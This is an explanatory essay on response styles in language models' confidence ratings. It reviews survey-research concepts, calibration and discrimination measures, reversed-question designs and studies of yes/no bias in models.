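# Response styles in the confidence ratings of language models

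## What are response styles, and how does a language model state its confidence?

A large language model generates text in reply to a question, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Anyone who relies on the answers needs a way to decide which to check, and the easiest is to ask the model how sure it is. It replies with a rating, such as a percentage or a label like "fairly sure". Survey researchers have collected ratings from people for most of a century, and they know that a rating depends on both what a person thinks and how that person tends to use scales. They call this tendency a response style. Some respondents agree with nearly everything, and others hardly ever leave the middle of the scale. If language models have similar habits, a model's "95%" contains less information about the particular answer than a reader would assume, and a habit of choosing high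 numbers could be mistaken for overconfidence.

Take the question "What is 952 − 55?", which comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. The right answer is 897. A user who wants to know how sure a model is of it could write any of these prompts:

- "How likely is it that 897 is correct? Give a number from 0 to 100."
- "How sure are you that 897 is correct: very unsure, unsure, undecided, sure or very sure?"
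- "Is 897 correct? Answer yes or no."
- "You may answer the question or pass. A wrong answer costs you a point." (This prompt goes out before the model has answered.)

The formats allow different habits. A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 values, and its midpoint, 50, has its own meaning in everyday speech. The yes/no question has no midpoint, but a respondent who tends to agree will tend to say yes. With the offer to pass, the only habit that can appear is a general tendency to answer or to pass.

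Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its output, as a number, a label or a choice. Papers usually call it verbalized or verbal confidence. Researchers also measure confidence in two ways without asking the model for a rating.

One is token probability. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can read off the probability the model gave to "897". Lin and colleagues pointed out that this is the probability of a particular wording, so a model may be confident in a claim and still give each of its many paraphrases a low probability. They therefore also used a variant in which they showed the model its answer with the words "True/false" and read off the probability of "True".

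Researchers can also measure confidence by sampling agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Just Ask for Calibration*, with ten runs per question, partly because many companies did not release token probabilities.

Neither measure requires the model to pick a point on a rating scale, so most response styles cannot affect either one. The probability of "True" is a borderline case because a general tendency to favour "True" would still raise it.

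### Habits of using a scale

*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) describes response styles as tendencies to answer survey questions in certain ways whatever the questions are about. It lists eight styles. Four have received most of the research, and each of those can be measured with a simple count. The counting rules below follow *resp_styles* (Roth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2025), the manual page of a function for analysing survey data. The last column applies them to an invented respondent who gave the ratings 5, 5, 4, 3, 5, 1, 4, 5, 3, 5 on a scale where 5 means "strongly agree".

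| Style | Tendency | Count on a 1–5 scale | Invented respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | to agree regardless of content | share of 4s and 5s | 70% |
| Disacquiescence | to disagree regardless of content | share of 1s and 2s | 10% |
| Extreme responding | to choose the end points | share of 1s and 5s | 60% |
| Midpoint responding | to choose the middle | share of 3s | 20% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a 5 counts both as agreement and as an extreme answer. This overlap makes confidence ratings hard to interpret. Suppose a model rates all its answers "very sure", the top of five steps. By these counts it shows complete acquiescence and complete extreme responding, but we can't tell from the counts which of the two habits produced the ratings, or whether they reflect a habit at all. If 98% of the answers are right, "very sure" is a sensible rating for nearly all of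 them.

With people, researchers get around this problem by counting responses across many unrelated questions, assuming that nobody's real opinions would all point the same way. *Response biases*, by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, traces how this became the preferred practice and cites a recommendation of 14 separate questions for each style. The method is harder to apply to confidence ratings, because high confidence may be justified for a capable model on questions as unrelated as arithmetic and history.

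Weijters (2006), in *Response styles in consumer research*, places response styles in the last step of a standard account of how people answer survey questions. In that account, a person understands the question, retrieves relevant memories and forms a judgement. The person may then edit the judgement, for example to make a better impression, and finally maps it onto one of the available options. The wish to look good belongs to the editing step, and survey researchers treat it as a separate problem from response styles. Wetzel and colleagues also separate the two, because a respondent has to read and understand a question to give the socially desirable answer but can tick "agree" without taking in the content. They also distinguish careless answering from response styles, since a careless respondent need not prefer any particular option.

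A language model may not go through these human stages. Weijters is cautious about them even for people, because a researcher who has only the question and the answer cannot work out everything that happened in between. But his definition of a style does not depend on the stages. Two respondents differ in style if we would expect them to give different ratings even when they hold the same underlying judgement. A style can shift all of a respondent's ratings. It can also affect how much the ratings change with the judgement, so that one person uses the whole scale and another stays within a few points.

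Researchers cannot observe the judgement behind an attitude rating. They have no independent fact about how much someone values healthy food, for example, to compare with the rating. Weijters restricted his dissertation to such questions and left out probabilities, which may have an observable counterpart. Confidence ratings can be checked, because one can collect all the answers that a model rated at 90 and see how many were right. This shows whether the ratings fit the facts, but not whether a bad fit comes from a bad judgement or from a habit in mapping the judgement onto the scale. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling these two causes apart.

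Response styles can be strong enough to create correlations between unrelated attitudes. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, analysed large representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. Their measures included health consciousness, quality consciousness, environmental consciousness and ethnocentrism. One would expect the first three to correlate with each other, but there is no obvious reason for any of them to correlate with ethnocentrism. In the raw ratings, however, ethnocentrism correlated with health consciousness at 0.28, quality consciousness at 0.19 and environmental consciousness at 0.15. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that these correlations fell to 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01 when the analysis controlled for response styles. The expected correlations fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.20 for health and quality, from 0.33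 to 0.15 for health and environment, and from 0.31 to 0.13 for quality and environment.

A plausible mechanism is that people who tend to agree will agree with statements about both vitamins and foreign goods, and this alone makes the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. However, Baumgartner and Steenkamp found that response styles can bias correlations in either direction, depending on how the styles themselves correlate.

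These are people's attitude ratings, and the lesson applies only partly to models' confidence ratings. The false correlations arose because thousands of respondents differed in style, but a study of a single model has only one respondent. In such a study, a style would more likely shift all of the model's ratings up or down, or compress them into a narrower range. This would be most misleading when comparing models. For example, if one model's average confidence is 92 and another's is 80, a reader could mistake a difference in style for greater overconfidence in the first.

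In survey research, the response style a researcher observes on one scale depends on both the respondent and the scale, which is a reason not to treat it as a fixed trait. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite evidence that people keep their styles through a whole questionnaire and over a year, and in the case of acquiescence over four years. But in the studies they review, labeling every step of the scale increased the surplus of agreement over disagreement and reduced extreme responding, and midpoint responding emerged on scales with nine or more options.

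### What people do with a 0–100 scale

The nearest human counterpart to a model's confidence rating is a person's answer to a survey question about chances. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked people for the percent chance of future events. The scale allows answers to the nearest 1%, but people use only a small share of the available values.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied percent-chance answers in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people. They used seven waves of data from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 such answers per respondent. The answers show heaping, meaning they pile up on a few round values, in this case multiples of 5 and 10. Of the more than 56,000 answers about the chance of living to 75, 22% were exactly 50, another 20% were 0 or 100,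 and only 1.4% were not multiples of 5.

People round unevenly along the scale. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends than in the centre, and only about 5% did the reverse. This may be because the difference between 1% and 5% matters for many decisions, while the difference between 51% and 55% rarely does. This is a guess, since, as the authors note, the answers reveal how people round but not why. People also preferred 25 and 75 to other numbers that end in 5.

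The habits were fairly stable. When Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents by how coarsely they rounded, about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. Respondents with more education or better cognitive scores tended to round less. This stability let the researchers use a person's whole record to estimate how coarsely that person rounds, and then read each answer as a range. If someone's answers in the centre are all multiples of 10, for example, an answer of 60 means a belief somewhere around 60. The journal version, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), checked the method against a further wave of the survey.

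The answer 50 is a special case because it can mean either that an event is as likely as not or "I have no idea". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) looked at surveys in which people estimated the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and far too many answered 50. In their two studies, the excess of 50s disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options instead of a blank to fill in. They concluded that the open question leads some people to write 50 in the sense of "fifty-fifty", to express that they don't know.

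Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying within ten years, and then to indicate whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents explained 50% as "don't know" more often than other answers. People with little education or weak number skills answered 50% more often, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for the link. The "don't know" probabilities also correlated less with age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which should be related to survival.

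*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), by the same authors, randomly assigned a representative Dutch sample to answer in a blank field or on one of two visual scales, a line from 0% to 100% with or without a magnifier. Both visual scales reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people with weak number skills. Where the formats differed in validity, the visual scales seemed slightly better. So at least part of the excess of 50% answers comes from the response format.

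Some answers of 50 are real forecasts, however, and the share of 50s depends heavily on the question. In Giustinelli and colleagues' data, the share ranges from 2%, for the chance of receiving $2,500 from others over ten years, to 34%, for the chance that the stock market will rise within a year. Few people know much about next year's stock market, and 50 is a defensible forecast for those who don't. A model's 50 could have the same double meaning, but this evidence is about people, and models would need to be studied separately.

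### From training models to rate themselves to testing the scale

Two properties, calibration and discrimination, make stated confidence useful. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates 90 are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model's ratings can have either property without the other. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that rates all its right answers 96 and all its wrong ones 94 discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong.

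The early experiments on stated confidence used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each training example paired one of the model's own answers with the model's accuracy on that type of problem, written as a number or as one of five words. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, where lower is better), against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4.

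In that paper, the trained model seemed to output a number such as 96% only if that exact number had occurred in training. Meaningful words such as "lowest" also worked slightly less well than meaningless names for the same five steps. Both findings suggest that the options themselves influence the ratings.

A year later, Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without training them to do so. They tested five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, on general-knowledge questions, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, stated confidence had a calibration error (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for confidence based on agreement among sampled answers. On science questions the gain was small, 0.234 against 0.256, until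 they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which reduced the error to 0.065. Discrimination, measured by how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are discarded, barely changed, from 0.752 with sampling agreement to 0.763 with four guesses.

They also let the models choose from a list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. One conversion used the numbers that 123 people had given the phrases in a survey. The other used how often the model was right when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions. On the misconception questions, the second conversion lowered ChatGPT's calibration error from 0.306 to 0.125 and GPT-4's from 0.241 to 0.082. This improvement would appear if the models' confidence was accurate but they used the phrases in an unusual way, and also if they were consistently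 overconfident.

Most of this work varied the prompts and the training but treated the range from 0 to 100 as a neutral instrument, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out. That paper varied the scale instead. Across several families of models, the ratings clustered on a few round numbers, much as people's do, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better confidence signals than one from 0 to 100.

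## How can a response style be told apart from a real judgement of confidence?

Suppose a model rates 100 of its answers at 95, and 80 of them are right. The model may have overestimated how reliable those answers are, or it may give 95 almost whenever it is asked for a percentage. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found similar gaps. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those it rated 100. These were the ratings each model gave most often, and Dai and Wang took the gaps as a sign that they were default outputs. The gaps alone don't establish this, because a model that overestimated its accuracy would also produce them.

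Which explanation is right matters to users, because a default rating is the same for good and bad answers and so can't help anyone decide which ones to check. An inflated judgement may still be higher for good answers, in which case the ratings are useful once someone has worked out how much to discount them.

### Asking the question in reverse

Survey researchers deal with this problem by adding reverse-worded questions, which people with the same belief should answer at the opposite end of the scale. A neuroticism questionnaire might contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a person who agrees with everything agrees with both. For confidence, the natural pair is "How likely is it that this answer is right?" and "How likely is it that this answer is wrong?"

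Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express the idea as a formula:

response = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a forward question and −1 for a reversed one. The trait is whatever the question is about, which for confidence is the model's belief that its answer is right. The bias is a constant pull towards one end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, and leaving out the noise, this gives:

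- forward answer = belief + bias
- reverse answer = 100 − belief + bias

Because the bias has the same sign in both lines and the belief has opposite signs, subtracting one answer from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the belief. The belief is 50 plus half the difference between the answers, and the bias is half their sum, minus 50.

Suppose a model gives 90 for "how likely right" and 40 for "how likely wrong". Its estimated belief is 50 plus half the difference, which is 75, and its estimated bias is half the sum minus 50, which is +15. If it gives 95 for both, the estimated belief is 50 and the bias is +45, so the 95 provides no information about whether the answer is right. If it gives 95 and 5, the estimated bias is zero. If only 80% of such answers are right, the overconfidence seems to lie in the judgement rather than in the response style.

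The formula covers only one kind of response style, a pull towards one end of the scale, so other styles can still distort its estimate of the belief. Suppose a model has a belief of 75 and a habit of extreme responding, which turns 75 into 95 and 25 into 5. Its two answers add up to 100, so the formula estimates zero bias and includes the exaggeration in its estimate of the belief. Midpoint responding could instead produce answers of 60 and 40, which would look like a weak belief. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out both habits and that including them would require more from the design of the questionnaire. The formula would also miss a fixed default whose ratings add up to 100, such as 95 for "right" and 5 for "wrong" whatever the answer is.

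A single pair also can't separate bias from noise, so the method needs many pairs.

### Fifty-six models and a personality questionnaire

Meyer and colleagues applied the formula to 56 models, treating each as one respondent. They used a 300-item personality inventory with roughly equal numbers of forward and reversed items, and compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same inventory.

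One test correlates respondents' average forward answers with their average reverse answers. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, the two averages rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive. In people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits, while in models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81.

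The researchers add 1 to each correlation and divide by 2 to get the share of the variation that is due to bias. This share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The shares are calculated from the correlations alone, so they are not further evidence.

The correlations stayed positive, ranging from +0.55 to +0.74, when the five models that gave the same number to every item were excluded. Models can misread the "not" that many reversed items contain, but dropping those items changed the correlations by less than 0.1. Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split in yes/no answers, with some models leaning strongly to yes and others strongly to no.

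The earlier paper *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) found a more uniform pattern, in which all the models tested leaned towards agreement. It used a 50-item test and a measure of "agree bias" equal to twice the bias in the formula above. On a five-point scale, agree bias was near zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

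The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models' confidence ratings that comes from habit, not the share of any one model's rating. A bias common to all 56 models would not show up in it, and if the models hardly differed in the trait, even modest biases would account for most of the variation. The panel also consisted mostly of small open models (46, with 1 to 70 billion parameters). The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias on average (0.23 against 0.48, with 0.09 for the average person), although among the open models bias fell only weakly with size.

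Above all, the items measured personality. Some of them, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body or a social life, and a model may have nothing to report about these. A habit can then influence the answer more than it can when the model is asked whether 952 − 55 is 897. So the study is a reason to look for the same bias in confidence ratings, but it doesn't show how large that bias would be.

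On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were highly consistent, with values of Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of how well the items of a scale agree) between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the consistency fell to around zero. This matters for confidence ratings because a set of questions that all ask how likely an answer is to be right resembles a scale with no reversed items. Consistent ratings across such a set could therefore come from a response style rather than a real judgement of confidence.

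### Reversed questions about probabilities

Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to measuring confidence, because they had models estimate the probability of a statement and of its opposite. Neither study had models rate their own answers.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In most of them, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, stated its probabilities, they added up to 1.054 on average. In Meyer and colleagues' formula, the bias is half the excess, so the model leaned towards "yes" by 2.7 points out of 100. When the researchers instead read the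 probability of "yes" off the model's first token, the sum fell short of 1 by 0.264, a lean of 13 points towards "no". The model and the questions were the same, so at least part of the lean must come from how the probability was obtained.

A constant bias doesn't fit the stated probabilities well. It would make every pair miss by 0.054, but the average absolute miss was 0.122. Most pairs were nearly consistent, but a few were badly inconsistent. The model gave more than 50% to both a statement and its negation in 47 pairs, and less than 50% to both in 10. The bias also came mostly from the negated questions. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the probabilities should average one third for "is X" and two thirds for "is not X". The model's averages were 0.9 points too high on the plain questions and 4.6 points too high on the negated ones, which looks more like trouble with "not"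 than a general habit of saying yes.

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested whether sensitivity to phrasing could explain why a model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite don't add up to one. They used three small open models in simulations of group opinion, in which a model sees its own earlier probability and those of its neighbours and then gives a new one. In some tests the opposite of a claim contained no negation. For example, a token was either red or blue, and they asked about each colour. They also reworded each claim without changing its meaning. The mismatch between opposites was two to ten times larger than the change from rewording, so general sensitivity to phrasing doesn't fully explain it.

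Here too, the mismatch varied. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the two probabilities from Qwen3-4B added up to 1.19 on average, equivalent to a bias of 9 points. The sum exceeded 1 by 0.35 for true claims but only 0.02 for false ones. A fixed habit of choosing high numbers should add about the same amount to both.

Researchers can also look for an upward lean without reversed wording, by asking about every option separately and adding up the answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the total across four answer options with the ideal of 100%. Li and colleagues did the same with the three labels for Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The total averaged 114%, which is more than any consistent set of beliefs could add up to.

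An inconsistency can also come from the judgement itself, though, rather than from the use of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgements break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's. They proposed, by analogy with a model of human probability judgement, that these errors arise as the judgement forms. The half-sum in Meyer and colleagues' formula would count some of them as response bias.

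### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Most studies of stated confidence ask the question in one direction only and compare the ratings with the facts. They use three main measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. One then averages these differences across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin that contains answers. The choice of bins matters when most ratings fall on two or three values, because most bins are then empty.

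AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when the ratings carry no information about correctness and 1 when every right answer is rated above every wrong one.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the rating, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

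Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each rating and the accuracy at that rating, so low values are good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each rating and the overall accuracy, so it is high when accuracy differs greatly from one rating to another. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it depends only on the proportion of answers that are right.

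The table compares three invented models. Each gives 100 answers and gets 70 right, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all of them.

| Ratings | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| 95 on 50 answers (45 right), 75 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.0325 | 0.04 | 0.2025 |

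The model that always says 70 gets a perfect ECE, although its ratings are as uninformative as the constant 50% in Tian and colleagues' example. The model that says 95 or 75 is overconfident by 5 points at 95 and by 25 points at 75, but a user who checks only the answers rated 75 will find 25 of the 30 mistakes. This model has a slightly better Brier score because its gain in resolution (0.04) is larger than its loss in reliability (0.0325).

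These measures can expose a pure default, since a model that always gives 95 has no resolution. They can't show where the third model's overconfidence comes from, because two different causes would produce the same numbers in the table. The model's real confidence may be 95 and 75, in which case it overestimates its own accuracy. Or its real confidence may be perfectly calibrated, at 90 and 50, but reported using only the top half of the scale, so that 0 comes out as 50, 50 as 75 and 90 as 95.

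A reversed question, which asks how likely the model is to be wrong, could help. If the model really believes its ratings of 95 and 75, it should answer 5 and 25. If it squeezes every answer into the top half of the scale, it should answer 55 and 75. The formula would then give a bias of +25 for both groups, which would reveal the habit. But subtracting that bias would give an estimate of 70 for a belief that is really 90, because squeezing the scale also halves the distance between the answers.

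Imel and Qi show that replacing both answers with the half-difference estimate lowers the Brier score, averaged over the two wordings, by a quarter of the squared mismatch. For the answers 90 and 40, which add up to 30 points too many, the reduction is 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225. The score for one of the wordings can still get worse. If the answer is right, for example, correcting the 90 to 75 raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.0625. Consistency is also no proof of knowledge, since a model that gives 50 every time is perfectly consistent.

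### Allowing for how hard the task is

Comparing AUROC across models or tasks can be misleading. When a task is easy for a model, the model also has better evidence for judging its own answers, so its AUROC tends to be higher even if it is no better at using that evidence.

Psychologists therefore use meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory describes a choice between two options as a comparison of an internal signal with a threshold. The quantity d′ is the distance between the average signals for the two options, in standard deviations, and it measures how well someone can tell them apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information that went into the choice, and a value of 0.7 means some of it was lost.

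Signal detection theory is useful for studying response styles because it separates the quality of the signal from the placement of the thresholds. In principle, a respondent who calls nearly everything "very sure" can have the same meta-d′ as one who uses the whole scale.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models did three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings carried much, but never all, of the available information. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, Mistral's ratings on whether a sentence came from speech or writing had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's ratings on the positive/negative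 task.

Meta-d′ has limits as well. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has cast doubt on whether the M-ratio is fully independent of ability and of bias in the ratings. Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) avoids it for open-ended questions, where no such choice exists, because it would require assumptions that the data don't support. Dai and Wang used a version of it on multiple-choice and mathematical questions, splitting the ratings into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean.

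### When random error looks like overconfidence

The explanations so far have been a poor judgement or a habit. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) pointed to a third possibility, that the judgement is good but the rating contains random error.

Suppose a model's judgement is 80 for a set of answers, and 80% of them are right. Each rating then comes out 10 points too high or too low by chance, so half the answers get a 90 and half get a 70. In both groups, 80% are right. The answers rated 90 therefore show 10 points of overconfidence, even though the judgement is perfect and the errors cancel out. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies of people and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether one sorted them by the rating or by the true probability.

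This bears on the figures at the start of the section. The answers that GPT-5.2 rated 95 were picked out for their high ratings, and some of those ratings will be high by chance. The argument is less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated most of its answers 100, because errors that go up as often as down can't move most ratings to the top of the scale.

The ends of the scale also distort confidence ratings. When people choose between two options, researchers usually let them rate their confidence from 50 to 100, since anyone below 50 should have picked the other option. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, observe that errors at the ends "have only one way to go", so a pure guess can only be rated 50 or higher, and a certainty only 100 or lower. As a result, the ratings show overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence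 on easy ones, known as the hard–easy effect.

Juslin and colleagues describe a second artefact that has the same result. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a few lucky correct answers raise accuracy and automatically lower overconfidence. In their review of studies with two-choice questions, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared once they controlled for both problems. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed mathematically that nearly every respondent, even a perfectly calibrated one, will show the effect across a series of tests. The effect would vanish only if the error in the ratings were far larger than the 12 to 17 points that studies of people suggest.

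Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain.

Models also show the hard–easy effect, and here the evidence directly concerns stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, each model was given a person's sex and current age, and had to estimate the age at death and the chance that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true chance from American life tables, so luck in individual outcomes did not affect the comparison. The average stated chance was 34% for a margin of one year, where the true chance was 10%, and 81% for a margin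 of 20 years, where the true chance was 92%.

Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence being a noisy signal that changes too little with difficulty. Error in the rating alone could hardly produce it. Because no rating can fall below zero, such error would raise the average when the underlying judgement is low. But to raise it from a correct 10% to 34%, the errors would have to be several times larger than those estimated for people.

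The same test can also reveal a default, because the question states the width of the margin and a rating that reflects a judgement should change with it. The slope measures how much overconfidence rose as the task became harder. A slope of 1 means that confidence stayed the same as the true chance fell, and a slope of 0 means that confidence fell by the same amount as the true chance. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, against a true chance of 53%. These results fit a model that gives a rating of about 80 whatever the question, but they also fit one that can't take the margin into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.09, so its ratings can't have been a default.

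Random error is also easier to measure in a model than in a person, because a question can be repeated without the model remembering its earlier answer. Imel and Qi gave each of their three models the same requests 80 times, at a setting that allows only a little randomness. When the request included evidence about the outcome, Qwen3-4B gave the same number every time. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaging the 80 answers reduced the mismatch between opposite wordings only from 0.184 to 0.168, so nearly all of the mismatch was systematic.

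## Do models tend to agree, or to say yes, when asked about their answers?

A quick way to check an answer is to show it to the model and ask "Is this correct?", allowing only yes or no. Researchers who can see the token probabilities turn the reply into a confidence score. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use the formula

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

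The division corrects for the probability that goes to other words. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A tendency to agree still raises the score, because the division does not correct for a preference between the two words.

If this habit tripled the odds of "yes" against "no", a score that should be 50% would become 75%, 90% would become 96%, and 10% would become 25%. The distortion is largest in the middle of the scale, where the model is least certain. The order of the scores stays the same, so the habit would not change AUROC. But anyone who accepts an answer whenever "yes" is more likely than "no" would now accept every answer whose score should be above 25%.

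Models can also tend to say no, as Qwen3.8-27B did in the first-token probabilities that Li and colleagues collected. These probabilities follow the same formula. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its negation. The word "not" doesn't explain this, because the model also gave too little probability to "the label is either A or B", which means the same as "the label is not C".

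### Do you agree, or do you disagree?

In surveys of people, acquiescence has an effect of about 10%, according to an estimate that Braun (2025) cites in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Braun looked for the same effect in five models, using 7,595 questions with known answers. The texts were all legal, although some of the tasks were linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five wordings, which for the definition task were:

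- "What type of sentence is this?", with the options "Definition" and "Other"
- "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?"

The first version is neutral, and its first option means the same as "yes" in the next three. If models acquiesce, they should say "yes" more often than they choose that option. In English, all five models did the opposite. They answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. The increase was 29% to 187% for "do you agree" and 21% to 148% for "don't you agree". There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

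In the "disagree" wording, "no" means that the sentence *is* a definition. In four of the five models, Braun still counted more "no" answers than there had been choices of the second option. The increase ranged from 6% for Mistral-Small-24B to 292% for Gemma-2-27B. For the fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, the number fell by 83%. Braun concluded that, in English, models lean towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

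I don't think the "disagree" results support this, because the comparison uses the wrong baseline.

Answering "no" to "do you disagree" means choosing the first option, yet all five models answered "no" less often than they chose that option in the neutral wording. The table gives the shares for English, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | First option, neutral wording | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Average "yes" |
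|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one question of each agree/disagree pair, so its average would be 50%. Four of the five models average 10 to 15 points above that, so they tend to answer "yes". The five averages range from 53% to 81% in Polish and from 43% to 67% in German.

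Llama-3.3-70B shows the clearest tendency to say "yes". On the definition task, it said "yes" for 758 of 1,337 sentences when asked if it agreed that the sentence was a definition, and for 1,316 when asked if it disagreed. It must therefore have said "yes" to both questions for at least 737 sentences. If it had simply read "disagree" as "agree", the two counts would be similar.

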